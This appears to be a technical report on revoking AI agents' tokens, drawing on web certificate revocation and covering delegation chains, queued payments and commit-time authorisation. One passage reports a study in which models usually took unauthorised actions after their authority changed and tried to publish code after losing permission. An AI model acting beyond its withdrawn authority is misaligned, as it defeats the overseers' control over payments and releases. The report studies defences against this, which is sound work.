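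Yabing Liu and other researchers tested browsers in 2015. According to a summary by Chung and colleagues, every popular browser accepted a certificate when it could not get the certificate's revocation status, and the mobile browsers never checked for revocation. Chrome's engineers had considered the problem and chosen another method, but users of the mobile browsers had no protection from revoked certificates even when the OCSP servers were working.

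### How often OCSP servers answered

Chung and colleagues tested whether OCSP servers were reliable enough for browsers to fail closed. From 25 April to 4 September 2018, they sent 14,634 requests an hour to 536 of these servers from each of six locations on four continents and in Australia. They counted a request as successful if the server returned the normal HTTP status code, 200.

At least one server failed to respond in every hour, from every location. The paper reports an average failure rate of 1.7%, but its rates for individual locations range from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. These figures are inconsistent, since the average cannot be lower than the lowest rate. Some servers also returned unusable content with a normal status code. Eight did so persistently, sending empty responses, the single character "0" or web page code.

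The outages matter more than the average, because a few companies ran the servers for many sites.

| Date in 2018 | Company running the servers | Length | Where requests failed | Popular sites affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Comodo | 2 hours | Oregon, Sydney and Seoul | About 163,000 |
| 27 August | DigiCert | 5 hours | Seoul | About 77,000 |

The Comodo outage affected about a quarter of the popular sites in the study. If browsers had failed closed, visitors in those three places could not have opened these sites without a stored response. Fourteen other OCSP servers failed at the same time because their addresses led to Comodo's.

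The hourly test probably overstates how often an ordinary user would have seen a failure, because it took at most 50 certificates from each server, which gave little-used servers as much weight as busy ones. Logs from Akamai, a large CDN, show that every request to an OCSP server succeeded over about 60 hours. However, those logs covered only about 20 servers, and 60 hours is short enough to miss an outage.

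### Stapled responses

In OCSP stapling, a website fetches the OCSP response itself and sends it to the browser with its certificate. The browser makes no lookup, so the visitor does not wait for one and the CA does not find out who is visiting the site. The website can reuse the signed response for every visitor until it expires.

Stapling alone does not stop an attacker with a stolen key, because the attacker can leave out the response. In 2015 the IETF standardised Must-Staple, a certificate extension that requires browsers to reject the certificate if no valid response comes with it. An issuer could then make browsers fail closed for one site without affecting the others.

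In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found the flag in only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or fewer than 0.03%. Of the major browsers they tested, only Firefox refused a flagged certificate that arrived without a response, though its iPhone app accepted it.

Faulty web servers added to the problem. If Nginx could not get a new response from the CA, it kept sending its old one until that expired. Apache stopped using its old response even if it was still valid, according to APNIC's *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2019), and sent either the CA's error or nothing. Firefox users complained to the website operator hboeck that they could not open his site for this reason. He had changed a setting to stop Apache passing on the CA's errors, but Firefox users still saw errors when the OCSP server was completely unavailable. An invoice gateway could have the same fault if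 it discarded a good introspection response as soon as a refresh failed.

Site owners also had a commercial reason to avoid the flag. Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that few wanted their site's availability to depend on an OCSP server they did not control.

Much of the system that the 2018 study measured has since been disappearing. heise online's *Schedule published* reports that the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for CAs, has made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Hosting companies are dropping stapling too. WordPress VIP's *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) warned customers that certificates with the Must-Staple flag would stop working on its platform, though the company found that no active customer had one.

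### Lists sent to the browser in advance

Browser makers returned to revocation lists but had browsers download them before the user visits a site. Hall (2011) proposed this in *Revocation Checking via Browser CRL/Cache Flushing*, posted to a Mozilla mailing list after an incident with fraudulent certificates. The proposed list would have been short because it would have included only certificates revoked because of major security breaches.

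Chrome's version, CRLSets, is also selective. Google collects the CAs' lists, removes revocations it considers less important and sends the rest to each copy of Chrome. APNIC counted 1,081 revoked certificates in Chrome's set, fewer than on the single Let's Encrypt list from April 2026, though APNIC's count may be several years old. A site owner who revokes a certificate therefore cannot assume that Chrome will refuse it.

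Mozilla's CRLite aims to include all revocations by compressing them. It uses Bloom filters, compact tables for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports a match for an item outside it. CRLite removes these errors in stages:

1. A first filter contains all the revoked certificates. Some valid certificates also match it by chance.
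2. Mozilla has a list of the certificates the filter must cover, so it can test them all and put the valid ones that match into a second filter.
3. Some revoked certificates match the second filter by chance, so they go into a third. Mozilla adds filters until no errors remain.

APNIC reports that this reduced 6.7 GB of certificate serial numbers to a 1.3 MB filter. The browser can check a certificate without contacting anyone, so an attacker cannot prevent the check by blocking traffic during one visit. The filter still goes out of date between downloads, and it cannot reliably check a certificate issued after Mozilla built it. This would be a serious drawback for agents whose tokens last five minutes.

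### Let's Encrypt turns off OCSP

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, is the largest CA by volume. It started with OCSP and no plans for revocation lists, but added them in 2022. On 7 May 2025 it stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates, and on 6 August, once the last certificates with those addresses had expired, it turned off its OCSP service.

Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason for ending the service. Each request showed the CA which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it could have kept some by accident, or a government could have compelled the CA to collect it.

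Aas's other reason is the effort of running the service. At its peak in early 2025, it received about 340 billion requests a month. The CDN handled more than 140,000 requests a second, and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000 a second. Akamai had donated the CDN service for ten years. Let's Encrypt has not published its OCSP costs, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025).

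Without a cache, 28,000 invoice agents would produce as many lookups as Let's Encrypt received at its peak. Token lookups are also harder to pass to a CDN. A CDN can send the same signed OCSP response to everyone who asks about a certificate, but an introspection response may differ for each service and usually concerns a token that only one agent uses.

The OCSP shutdown caused little disruption because so much software failed open, accepting certificates when it could not check their revocation status. *Intent to End OCSP Service*, a notice from Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, ISRG, advised operators of software such as private networks to check that it worked without OCSP, but said most implementations would keep working.

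### Six-day certificates

About 15 years ago, Langley proposed making certificates valid for only a few days and abandoning revocation. The CA would end a site's access by not renewing its certificate. He argued that a six-hour outage at the CA would not matter, because sites would still have valid certificates.

APNIC's history, published in April 2026, names nobody who has done this, but Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate in early 2025 and made six-day certificates available to all its subscribers on 15 January 2026. They last exactly 160 hours, according to McPherrin (2026) in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. He calls revocation unreliable and says that, with ordinary certificates, many users remain at risk for up to 90 days after a key is stolen.

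Six-day certificates remain optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* states that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026. Let's Encrypt will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that starts in March 2029. APNIC doubts that these shorter lifetimes will help much, since attacks now take only minutes or hours.

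The same lifetimes would be extremely long for an agent's token.

| Lifetime | Where it applies | Calls a revoked invoice agent could make at 5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Most Let's Encrypt certificates | 38,880,000 |
| 45 days | Let's Encrypt's planned maximum | 19,440,000 |
| 160 hours | Let's Encrypt's short-lived certificates | 2,880,000 |
| 5 minutes | The invoice agents' inline tokens | 1,500 |

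Langley's argument about outages depends on certificates lasting for days. A site that renews its 160-hour certificate halfway through has at least 80 hours left when an outage starts, so a six-hour outage does no harm. In the same outage, every agent with a 5-minute token would stop working within five minutes.

### Who should decide how fresh the evidence must be?

Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that the party accepting a certificate should decide how recent it must be, because that party is at risk if the certificate is out of date. In his example, an electronic badge-checker on the door of a sensitive room may need evidence from the past day that someone still works at the company, which the issuer's weekly revocation list cannot provide.

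Rivest also wanted the requester to supply the evidence, usually by getting a newly issued certificate. The party checking the certificate would only have to refuse an old one and ask for a newer one. If it needed fully current information, it could contact the issuer itself.

The invoice gateway can follow Rivest's rule with ordinary inline tokens, because each one contains its time of issue. The gateway could accept any unexpired token for reading invoices but require one no more than 60 seconds old for payments. A revoked agent could then make payments for at most another 60 seconds instead of 300. However, 1,000 agents making payments continuously would together need about 17 new tokens a second, and payments would stop within a minute if the issuer went down.

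He accepted that an issuer has some idea how long its statements will stay true, so he suggested that a certificate have a guaranteed period, when nobody needs to check for revocation, followed by a probable period, when a careful acceptor might ask for a newer certificate. A guarantee suits a fact such as an employee's name, but the manager could hardly give one for an agent that an attacker might hijack at any moment.

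McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”* that Rivest's objections depend on the setting, and that revocation lists are the most efficient method in some settings. Li and Feigenbaum report in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* that the two also questioned who bears the risk. An online shopper who sends a card number to a fake shop has limited liability, while the real shop may lose its reputation.

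Li and Feigenbaum mostly agree with Rivest. They accept that an insurer, rather than the shopper, may bear the loss, but only the acceptor can refuse a certificate when it arrives. The insurer can set a freshness rule and demand proof that the acceptor followed it before paying a claim. They add that no acceptor can insist on fresher evidence than the issuer publishes.

The point about insurers matters when an agent uses another company's tool. If the manager's agents send payment instructions to an outside bank, the bank decides whether to accept a token, but the manager's company may lose the money. The bank has little reason to pay for frequent checks unless the contract requires them and makes it liable when it skips one.

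### Where the parallel fails

A browser may connect to any of millions of unrelated sites, whose certificates come from many CAs, but it needs the status of only a few of those certificates. The invoice gateway constantly checks tokens from a single issuer. Li and Feigenbaum considered revocation lists a poor fit for browsers but a good one for a company's internal server that handles many requests. The failure of downloaded lists on the web is therefore weak evidence against using a revocation feed at a gateway.

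One company may also run both the issuer and the tools. Browser makers could not repair or expand Comodo's servers, so failing closed would have left their users dependent on servers the browser makers did not control. The invoice company can monitor its issuer, run spare copies and decide which calls to refuse in an outage. A hijacked agent also does not normally control the network between the gateway and the issuer the way the owner of a café's wireless network controls a visitor's connection. Privacy, Let's Encrypt's main objection to OCSP, matters less here because a company may legitimately monitor its own agents. These differences are smaller when agents call tools that other companies run.

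Agents' permissions also change more often than a website's identity. A bank's website may keep the same name for decades, so a six-day-old certificate is usually still correct. In the same six days, the manager may change a payment limit or drop a supplier several times. The web's revocation methods, like a revocation feed, can only end a credential early, not amend it.

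## Does revoking a token also stop sub-agents and work already under way?

When the manager revokes agent 0417's token, the agent may already have passed part of its authority to other agents and submitted payments that the payment system has accepted but not yet sent. Revoking the token may not stop those agents or payments, because they may not depend on it.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose agent 0417 lets agent 0982 handle one supplier's invoices, and 0982 passes the smallest ones to agent 1203. Agent 0417's token is valid from 09:00 to 09:05. At 09:01 the manager withdraws 0417's authority. She expects 1203 to stop too, since all of 1203's authority came from 0417.

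If the agents derived their tokens offline and the gateway checks them offline, agent 1203 carries on, because all three tokens in the chain it sends have valid signatures and have not expired. Its own token may last only a minute, but 0982 can sign a new one every minute until 09:05. At 5 calls a second, 1203 can make up to 1,200 more calls before then. If 0417's token covered an eight-hour task and the manager revoked it near the start, 1203 could make about 144,000.

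If the gateway checks every token in the chain against a revocation feed, a single entry for 0417's token stops all three agents. Stopping 0982 while leaving 0417 working is harder, because the issuer doesn't have the serial number of 0982's token and someone would have to find it in the gateway's logs.

### Looking up every ancestor

The gateway can instead look up the status of each token in the chain at every call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) suggests this as one of three ways to revoke delegated authority. In its example, a user asks a coordinating agent, Atlas, to plan a trip to Paris for up to $5,000. Atlas lets a flight agent, Skyway, reserve tickets for up to $1,500. Skyway's token contains a reference to Atlas's token, so the booking service can follow the chain back to the user. If the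 user has revoked Atlas's token, the service can refuse Skyway, even though nobody revoked Skyway's own token.

This lets someone cut off any branch of the chain, but the delay grows with the number of delegations. The next table assumes that the gateway does the lookups one at a time, that each takes 20 milliseconds, and that a different service answers each one. It also assumes that each service is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others.

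| Tokens in the chain | Added delay per call | Lookups a second for 5,000 calls | Downtime a month from lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 5,000 | 43 minutes |
| 3 | 60 ms | 15,000 | 129 minutes |
| 5 | 100 ms | 25,000 | 216 minutes |
| 10 | 200 ms | 50,000 | 430 minutes |

If one issuer holds all the records, the gateway can ask about the whole chain in one request, which avoids most of the extra work. The extra work remains when agents from several companies delegate to each other and each company keeps its own records. Caching also works well, because the same answer about 0417 applies to every agent below it.

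Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay and the dependence on a live service acceptable in most cases because network access is so widespread, but they give no measurements. In the cloud outages of 2025, the services themselves failed, which suggests that their reliability is a greater concern than network access.

Their other two suggestions avoid walking the chain. One is to use five-minute tokens. The other is to use a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set of valid tokens. Each token comes with a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails once someone removes the token and publishes a new value. The gateway still needs the latest value, so it can act on old data, as it can with a revocation feed. Subramanian and Sengupta also warn that the cryptography is complex.

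### Registering every sub-agent

The issuer can do this work once, when the manager revokes 0417, if it has a record of every agent below 0417. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes an identity service that keeps such records. Each registered agent has its own API key and, if another agent created it, a link to that parent. When someone deletes an agent, the service follows the links downwards and revokes all its descendants and their keys. The service would then need only one lookup to reject agent 1203's next request, however long the chain.

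The drawback, as with OAuth token exchange, is that agents can no longer delegate on their own. If the registry is down, 0982 can't create 1203. South notes that token exchange simplifies revocation but adds delay.

A registry also has to handle delegations made during a revocation. The issuer could miss a new sub-agent if 0982 registers it just after the issuer has listed 0982's descendants. The issuer should therefore block new registrations anywhere below 0417 before it starts revoking.

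There is little evidence yet of how well xChk's revocation works in practice. MacGuire tested the live service but did not time a revocation. He timed only public pages and rejected requests, which took about 160 milliseconds. The one outside service he documents uses xChk to log people in, not to control agents. Whoever integrates xChk supplies the delegation chain shown in its tokens. xChk does not build that chain from the parent links it follows during a revocation, so the chain and the links could differ on who is below whom.

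| | Derived and checked offline | Derived offline, every ancestor looked up | Registered with the issuer, looked up once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls 1203 can make after the manager revokes 0417 | Up to 1,200 | None, if the records are current | None, once the issuer has revoked the descendants |
| Lookups for each call by 1203 | None | 3, unless one service can answer for all | 1 |
| If the issuer is down | Agents can delegate and work until their tokens expire | Agents can delegate, but their calls fail | Agents can neither delegate nor make calls |

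### Agents with more than one source of authority

Revoking everything below 0417 can stop work that should continue. Suppose agent 0733 has also delegated work to 1203 under a separate grant. If the manager withdraws only 0417's authority, 1203 should still be able to work for 0733.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority in such cases. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from trusted sources, called roots. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a root. If *G* is the whole graph and *e* is the withdrawn delegation, the agents to revoke are:

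reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here "reach" means all the agents that a path from a root leads to. The formula therefore gives the agents that had such a path before the withdrawal but not afterwards. If 0733's delegation to 1203 still stands, 1203 is not among them.

Revocations also have to be calculated together. If the company withdraws both 0417's and 0733's delegations to 1203, then 1203 has no authority left, even though neither withdrawal alone would cut it off. A system that calculates the two results separately and combines them would not revoke any agent. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

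Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and compared several rules on 1,960 withdrawn delegations.

| Rule | Share of withdrawals with exactly the right result | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the sub-agent and everything below it | 35.7% | Stops agents that still have another source of authority |
| Do the same, but only within one organisation | 49.0% | Misses agents that other organisations run |
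| Revoke only agents with no remaining path | 100% | None |

The 100% is expected, because the same rule defines a correct result. The other two rules' failures are more informative, although their frequency depends on the workflows chosen. Revoking everything below the sub-agent wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases that tested this. The rule confined to one organisation missed someone in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation.

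VERA also lets a gateway verify the result from signed evidence without contacting a central server. The check took about 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 for 2,000, and the gateway runs it once per revocation, not at every call. But each agent's organisation must sign a full list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and the organisations must jointly sign a list of all authorised agents. An agent therefore can't delegate unless someone else updates a record, which removes much of the freedom of offline derivation.

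In October 2025, South called revocation largely unsolved because it was difficult to notify agents further down a chain of offline tokens. The white paper listed partial answers, including pushed security events, operation budgets and OpenID Provider Commands. These commands let an identity provider send a service a signed instruction to end a user's session. VERA does not solve the delivery problem. Liu and colleagues leave delivery and delay out of scope, and their result is exact only for revocations that the gateway has received. Their result does identify which agents to stop, at least where one surviving path is enough to keep an agent authorised. A company that requires two managers to approve the same agent would need a different formula.

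South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. If the company revokes 0417's tokens but other services still list it as a trusted agent, the agent may be able to regain access. After a compromise, the company should delete the agent's identity and tell every service that recognised it.

### Work accepted before the revocation

Suppose that at 09:00:50 agent 0417 schedules a $340 payment for the 17:00 batch. The gateway finds the agent's token valid and passes the payment to the payment system, which queues it. Ten seconds later the manager revokes 0417 and all its sub-agents. Every gateway refuses their calls from then on, but the payment still goes out at 17:00 because the payment system needs no further call from the agent to send it.

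| Work under way | What keeps it going |
|---|---|
| A payment queued for 17:00 | The entry in the payment system's queue |
| Money reserved for a supplier | The reservation held by the bank |
| A payment that timed out | A retry that uses the payment system's own credentials |
| A monthly payment | A timer that creates a new payment each month |

Cancelling the agent's task may not stop the work either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a client ask a service to cancel a task. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a reply to this request does not prove that the underlying work has stopped. The manager could receive a reply that the cancellation succeeded, revoke the token and see the agent's process exit, while another program continues a job from the queue.

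The 09:00:50 check correctly showed that 0417 could make a payment at that moment, but by 17:00 the manager may have withdrawn that permission, lowered the limit or dropped the supplier. Tallam compares three times at which a system can check an agent's authority. Checking only when a task starts is simple, but the agent may later use data that has become off limits. Checking at each access avoids this, but the task may stop halfway and someone may have to undo part of it. Checking before the result goes out prevents an unauthorised result, but may waste the work already done.

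Tallam treats the choice as a matter of governance, and the right choice depends on why the manager revoked the agent. She would probably want 0417's queued payments to reach the suppliers if it had finished its job, but she would want the payments stopped if an attacker had hijacked it. A revocation request therefore needs to specify what should happen to accepted work, because neither a token's expiry time nor `"active": false` does.

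### Checking again when the payment goes out

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking authority at the last point where a service can still withhold an action. For the queued payment, that is just before the batch sends the money. The check and the payment have to happen as one indivisible step, because otherwise the manager could revoke the agent's access after the check but before the payment.

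This commit-time authorisation requires an approval that still stands and covers the exact payment. The facts behind the approval must still be true, any earlier steps must be complete, and the agent or process must still have permission to act. These conditions must all hold for the same approval. For example, suppose the manager approves version 1 of an invoice, the supplier corrects it, and she approves version 2 but then withdraws that second approval. Her first approval still stands, and version 2 is still the current invoice. A system that checked these two facts separately could pay version 2 without her approval.

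If one system holds the approvals and another sends the money, the approval system issues a short-lived reservation that can be used once, for one specific payment. The payment system uses up the reservation as it pays. The reservation is in effect an inline token for a single action, so a revocation that arrives while it is still valid may not stop the payment.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in which agent products had acted without proper approval. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other 5, the product still relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone had rewritten an approved script.

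The study then gave five models 18 service tasks and told them the authorisation rule. The tasks differed in which fact changed, and in whether the agent was notified of the change or had a tool to look it up. Without a notice or other signal, all five models usually completed their tasks by taking unauthorised actions, even when one of their tools would have revealed the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. (Fable's figures cover only the requests that its provider answered.) A company therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it has lost its authority, or on every model to stop when told.

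Enforcement by the service worked better. In coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs, then tried to publish the fixes after losing permission. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published all 12 releases, while one that also checked the agent's permission published none. In LangChain, another agent framework, the added check stopped 28 unauthorised actions that the normal software carried out. In separate timing tests, a process of about 50 milliseconds took on average less than a millisecond longer with the study's checking software than with a more direct authorisation check.

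Refusing an action at the end can waste the work done before it. In the coding tasks, the agents saved most of their work by publishing to a test environment, which they had separate permission to do, after 11 of 12 refusals. But their instructions included this alternative, and an invoice agent that loses its authority to pay a supplier may have no comparable option.

The guarantee covers only whether an unauthorised action goes through. Santos-Grueiro places recovery and the completion of authorised work out of scope, and notes that an outage at the issuer may abort an action or let a reservation expire unused. The results therefore don't measure how much work an outage would disrupt. The guarantee also assumes that issuers are honest, the policy lists every relevant fact, and no action can bypass the check.

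### When is a revocation complete?

A final check protects one service, but the manager may also want to know whether anything anywhere can still act on the authority she gave to 0417. Zhu and Wang define root-scoped quiescence as the state in which nothing can. The "root" is the original grant, and the definition covers only work that depends on it, so other work can continue.

For the manager's grant, a revocation is complete when:

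- every service that could carry out an action under the grant has put up a barrier, called a fence, against further actions;
- each service has a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before its fence went up;
- every remaining task, credential, queue entry, timer and reservation has ended, can no longer cause an action, or has moved to another valid grant;
- the services have accounted for every piece of work that was on its way from one to another.

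The issuer starts by retiring the current version of the grant, a step called the cut. Nobody can then create or extend authority under it. The issuer also freezes a list of the services involved and the work in transit between them. But the cut does not reach the services instantly:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:50 | 0417 queues a payment for 17:00 | It waits in the queue |
| 09:01:00 | The issuer retires the grant | Nobody can delegate under it any more |
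| 09:01:03 | 0417 makes another payment | The payment system accepts it, having no fence yet |
| 09:01:05 | The payment system puts up its fence | It creates a receipt for the 09:01:03 payment |
| 17:00:00 | The batch reaches the queued payment | The payment system refuses it |

The last step works only if the payment system checks the fence when it runs the batch. If the system makes its final decision when a payment enters the queue, the queued payment counts as already accepted. That payment gets a receipt and goes out, and the revocation still counts as complete under the definition. The manager would know about the payment but would have to cancel it separately.

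Each service sends a signed report, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts: the grant is quiescent, it is not, or the evidence is insufficient. A service that fails to reply never counts as finished. The verifier also matches each item of work one service sends with its arrival or rejection at another. Without this check, two services could truthfully report that they had nothing left to do while a payment instruction was travelling between them.

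Agent 1203 can keep working for 0733 only if the system records a switch to 0733's grant and that grant is sufficient on its own. The switch must cover the same remaining work and no more. Otherwise, 1203 could finish 0417's withdrawn tasks because it still had permission to do other things.

Zhu and Wang tested this with 17 cases on a local system. In some of them, a separate process had already scheduled an action when the test cancelled the task or revoked its authority:

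| What the test did | Late actions that went through |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the grant without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the grant and put up a fence | 0 of 2 |
| The same, then restarted the system | 0 of 1 |
| The same, with a process that still had old data | 0 of 1 |

All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error. In these cases the fence, not the cancellation or the cut, stopped the late action. Each case was run only once or twice, with no outside service, so the results cannot show how often late actions occur or whether real payment systems could support the protocol.

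The requirement for a fence at every service will be hard to meet outside a single company. If a bank offers no way to block or list the payments it has accepted, the verdict can never be better than "insufficient evidence". The verdict also stays undecided if even one service is unreachable, though the fences at the other services keep working.

### What the token's form still decides

| After the manager revokes 0417 | Inline token, checked offline | Reference token, looked up at every call |
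|---|---|---|
| A new call by 0417 | Works until the token expires | Refused |
| A new call by 1203 | Works until the chain's tokens expire | Refused, if the lookup covers its ancestors |
| A payment already in the queue | Goes out | Goes out |

A lookup at every call still blocks new calls sooner after revocation, but neither form of token stops the queued payment. Only a further check at 17:00 can do that, and an inline token is poorly suited to it. If the payment system stored 0417's five-minute token with the payment and checked it again at 17:00, the token would have expired, but so would every honest agent's token, and their payments would be rejected too. The system needs to look up whether the manager's grant still stands, so the queue entry has to contain a reference to the grant even if the agent made its call with an inline token.

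The policy service then has to be available at 17:00, and with reference tokens it has to be available at 09:00 too. An outage at 17:00 need not do much harm because queued payments, unlike many live agent calls, can wait. The payment system can hold the batch until the policy service is back, as long as the suppliers' deadlines allow it.

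## Which design suits which agent action, and what have deployed systems chosen?

The invoice company can compare four designs under the same assumptions. Each of its 1,000 agents makes 5 calls a second, and the issuer goes down for 10 minutes while the payment tool keeps running. Agents with inline tokens renew them after 2.5 minutes. A gateway that has no usable answer refuses the call.

| Design | Most calls by one agent after revocation | Load on the issuer | Working time an average agent loses in the outage |
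|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup at every call | None | 5,000 lookups a second | 10 minutes |
| Lookup with a 30-second cache | 150 | 33 lookups a second | 9 minutes 45 seconds |
| 5-minute inline token | 1,500 | 7 renewals a second | 6 minutes 15 seconds |
| 5-minute inline token with a revocation feed | 75 | 7 renewals a second, plus a download every 10 seconds by each gateway | 6 minutes 15 seconds, or 9 minutes 40 seconds if the gateway refuses calls once the feed is 30 seconds old |

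The numbers of calls after revocation are based on the longest delays worked out earlier, which are 30 seconds for a newly stored answer, 300 seconds for a newly issued token and 15 seconds for a feed like Legant's. The zero for uncached lookups assumes that the issuer's own records are current.

The 33 lookups a second come from the introspection formula, which here assumes one shared cache. The 7 renewals a second are 1,000 agents divided by 150 seconds, rounded.

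In the outage, agents keep working for an average of about 15 seconds on a stored answer, or 3 minutes 45 seconds on an inline token, and then stop. The company loses 3 million calls with uncached lookups and about 1.9 million with inline tokens. If the gateway requires a recent feed, it accepts calls for only the first 30 seconds after a download, and the gap between downloads can last 610 seconds.

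Like the events in Microsoft's CAE, the feed lets the company issue longer tokens without slowing down ordinary revocations. The agents' 5-minute tokens would expire during the 10-minute outage even with the feed. With one-hour tokens renewed after 30 minutes, every agent could keep working through the outage, as long as the gateway accepted an old feed. A revoked agent could still make only 75 calls in normal operation. If the outage began just after the revocation, the agent could make about 3,000 calls before the feed returned, and an attacker who kept the feed blocked could make up to 18,000.

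### A method for choosing

No design has the best figure in every column, so the company must choose a design for each action. It must estimate the harm from one wrongful call, the fastest rate at which an agent could make such calls, and the cost of each minute of refused calls. It must also set the most it is willing to lose to one agent after revoking its access and before its first call is refused, which is $500 in this example.

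1. Estimate the harm from one wrongful call, leaving out whatever the company could undo or recover.
2. Divide the limit by that harm to get the number of wrongful calls the company can tolerate. If the result is less than one, the gateway must look up the agent's status at every call.
3. Otherwise, divide that number by the call rate. The result is the tolerable staleness in seconds.
4. For outages, compare the cost of refusing everyone for a minute with the harm one revoked agent could do in that minute, multiplied by the chance that such an agent is active. If refusing costs more, the gateway can carry on, but only until its information reaches the tolerable staleness.

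Step 2 must come before step 3, because a low call rate can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details once a day and a wrongful change costs $20,000. Step 3 alone would let the gateway use information 36 minutes old, even though one wrongful change costs 40 times the limit.

Here is the method applied to three actions, again with invented figures:

| | Read one invoice | Pay $100 | Change a supplier's bank details |
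|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per wrongful call, after recovery | $0.10 | $20 | $20,000 |
| Wrongful calls within the $500 limit | 5,000 | 25 | None |
| Tolerable staleness at 5 calls a second | 1,000 seconds | 5 seconds | None |
| Harm one revoked agent can do in a minute | $30 | $6,000 | $20,000 or more |
| Cost of refusing everyone for a minute | $50 | $1 | Almost nothing |
| Suitable design | 15-minute inline token, renewed after 5 minutes | Lookup, cached for at most 5 seconds | Lookup at every call |
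| In an outage | Carry on until tokens expire | Hold payments | Refuse |

Unauthorised reads cost little, but blocking legitimate reads is fairly expensive. A 15-minute token limits the loss from unauthorised reads to $450. An agent that renews its token after 5 minutes always has at least 10 minutes left when an outage begins, which is enough to outlast the one in the first table.

A wrongful payment goes to an approved supplier, so the company expects to recover $80 of each $100 as credit. But a revoked agent could still do $6,000 of harm in a minute, while honest suppliers can usually wait. Continuing to pay during the outage would make sense only if the chance that a revoked agent was active were below 1 in 6,000. An attacker who controls a revoked agent can also cause the outage, so the company shouldn't rely on that chance being small.

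Changing bank details does the most harm because it redirects later payments, including those that honest agents make within their limits.

### Where the answer flips

Whether the 15-minute token suits reading invoices depends on what they contain and how many one call returns. If each invoice held personal data worth $1 to a thief, the tolerable staleness would fall to 100 seconds, and the token would last too long. If an agent could export 100,000 invoices at once, a single wrongful call would cost $10,000 even at 10 cents an invoice, so the gateway would have to check the agent's status first. *OpenPort Protocol* puts bulk exports in its highest risk tier, with destructive writes, and most read-only tools in its lowest.

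If the payment gateway limits each agent to one payment every 10 seconds, the tolerable staleness rises from 5 seconds to 250, so a feed, a 30-second cache or a 4-minute inline token would be enough. The limit also reduces the harm from one revoked agent to $120 a minute. If an early-payment discount were about to expire and refusing payments cost the company $200 a minute, the gateway could keep approving them for up to 250 seconds during a policy service outage.

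The rate limit also reduces losses before anyone notices the problem, which no token design does. In the earlier example, a hijacked agent worked for two hours before a supplier phoned. If every call had been a $100 payment, the agent could have made 36,000 payments without the rate limit, for a loss of $720,000 after recovery. With the limit, it could have made 720, for a loss of $14,400.

The gateway could instead accept a request to change a supplier's bank details on a cached answer if the company made the change reversible. The company could hold each request for a day and phone the supplier on a number it already had, so a wrongful request would cost about $10 in staff time. It would still need a fresh check when the change took effect. *OpenPort Protocol* uses a similar arrangement, in which a write normally creates a draft for a person to review. Administrators can allow automatic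 execution, preferably for a limited time.

However, *OpenPort Protocol* requires revocation to take effect immediately at every endpoint, regardless of risk, so a system can't rely on expiry or a cache even for reading an invoice. This is simpler to audit, but based on the figures above, it stops harmless work in every outage.

The method has two weaknesses. It relies on an estimate of harm, so a company that underestimates the harm tenfold will accept information ten times too old. It also considers only one revoked agent at a time. If one fraudulent invoice could hijack all 1,000 agents, the $500 limit would have to cover all of them together, and the tolerable staleness for reading would fall from 1,000 seconds to one.

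### Mixed designs

A company can use both kinds of token, with a gateway converting between them. An agent outside the company's network holds a reference token. The gateway looks it up, then passes a short-lived signed token to the services inside, which check it offline.

If each call passes through the gateway and then four internal services, and all five introspect the agent's token, the issuer receives 25,000 lookups a second. If only the gateway introspects it, the issuer receives 5,000, or 33 with a 30-second cache. The agent also can't read its token, so an outside supplier can't learn the company's payment limits from it.

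If the cache and the internal token each last 30 seconds, a revoked agent can keep making successful calls for up to 30 seconds after the revocation, and the work started by its last call can continue inside the company for another 30. If the issuer goes down, new calls stop once the cached answers expire, as with any cached lookup.

The gateway also needs an access token to pass to internal services. It can't use a signed introspection response for this, because services should refuse one as an access token. The issuer can supply the internal token, or the gateway can sign one. If the gateway signs tokens, an intruder who takes over the gateway can create any token the internal services accept.

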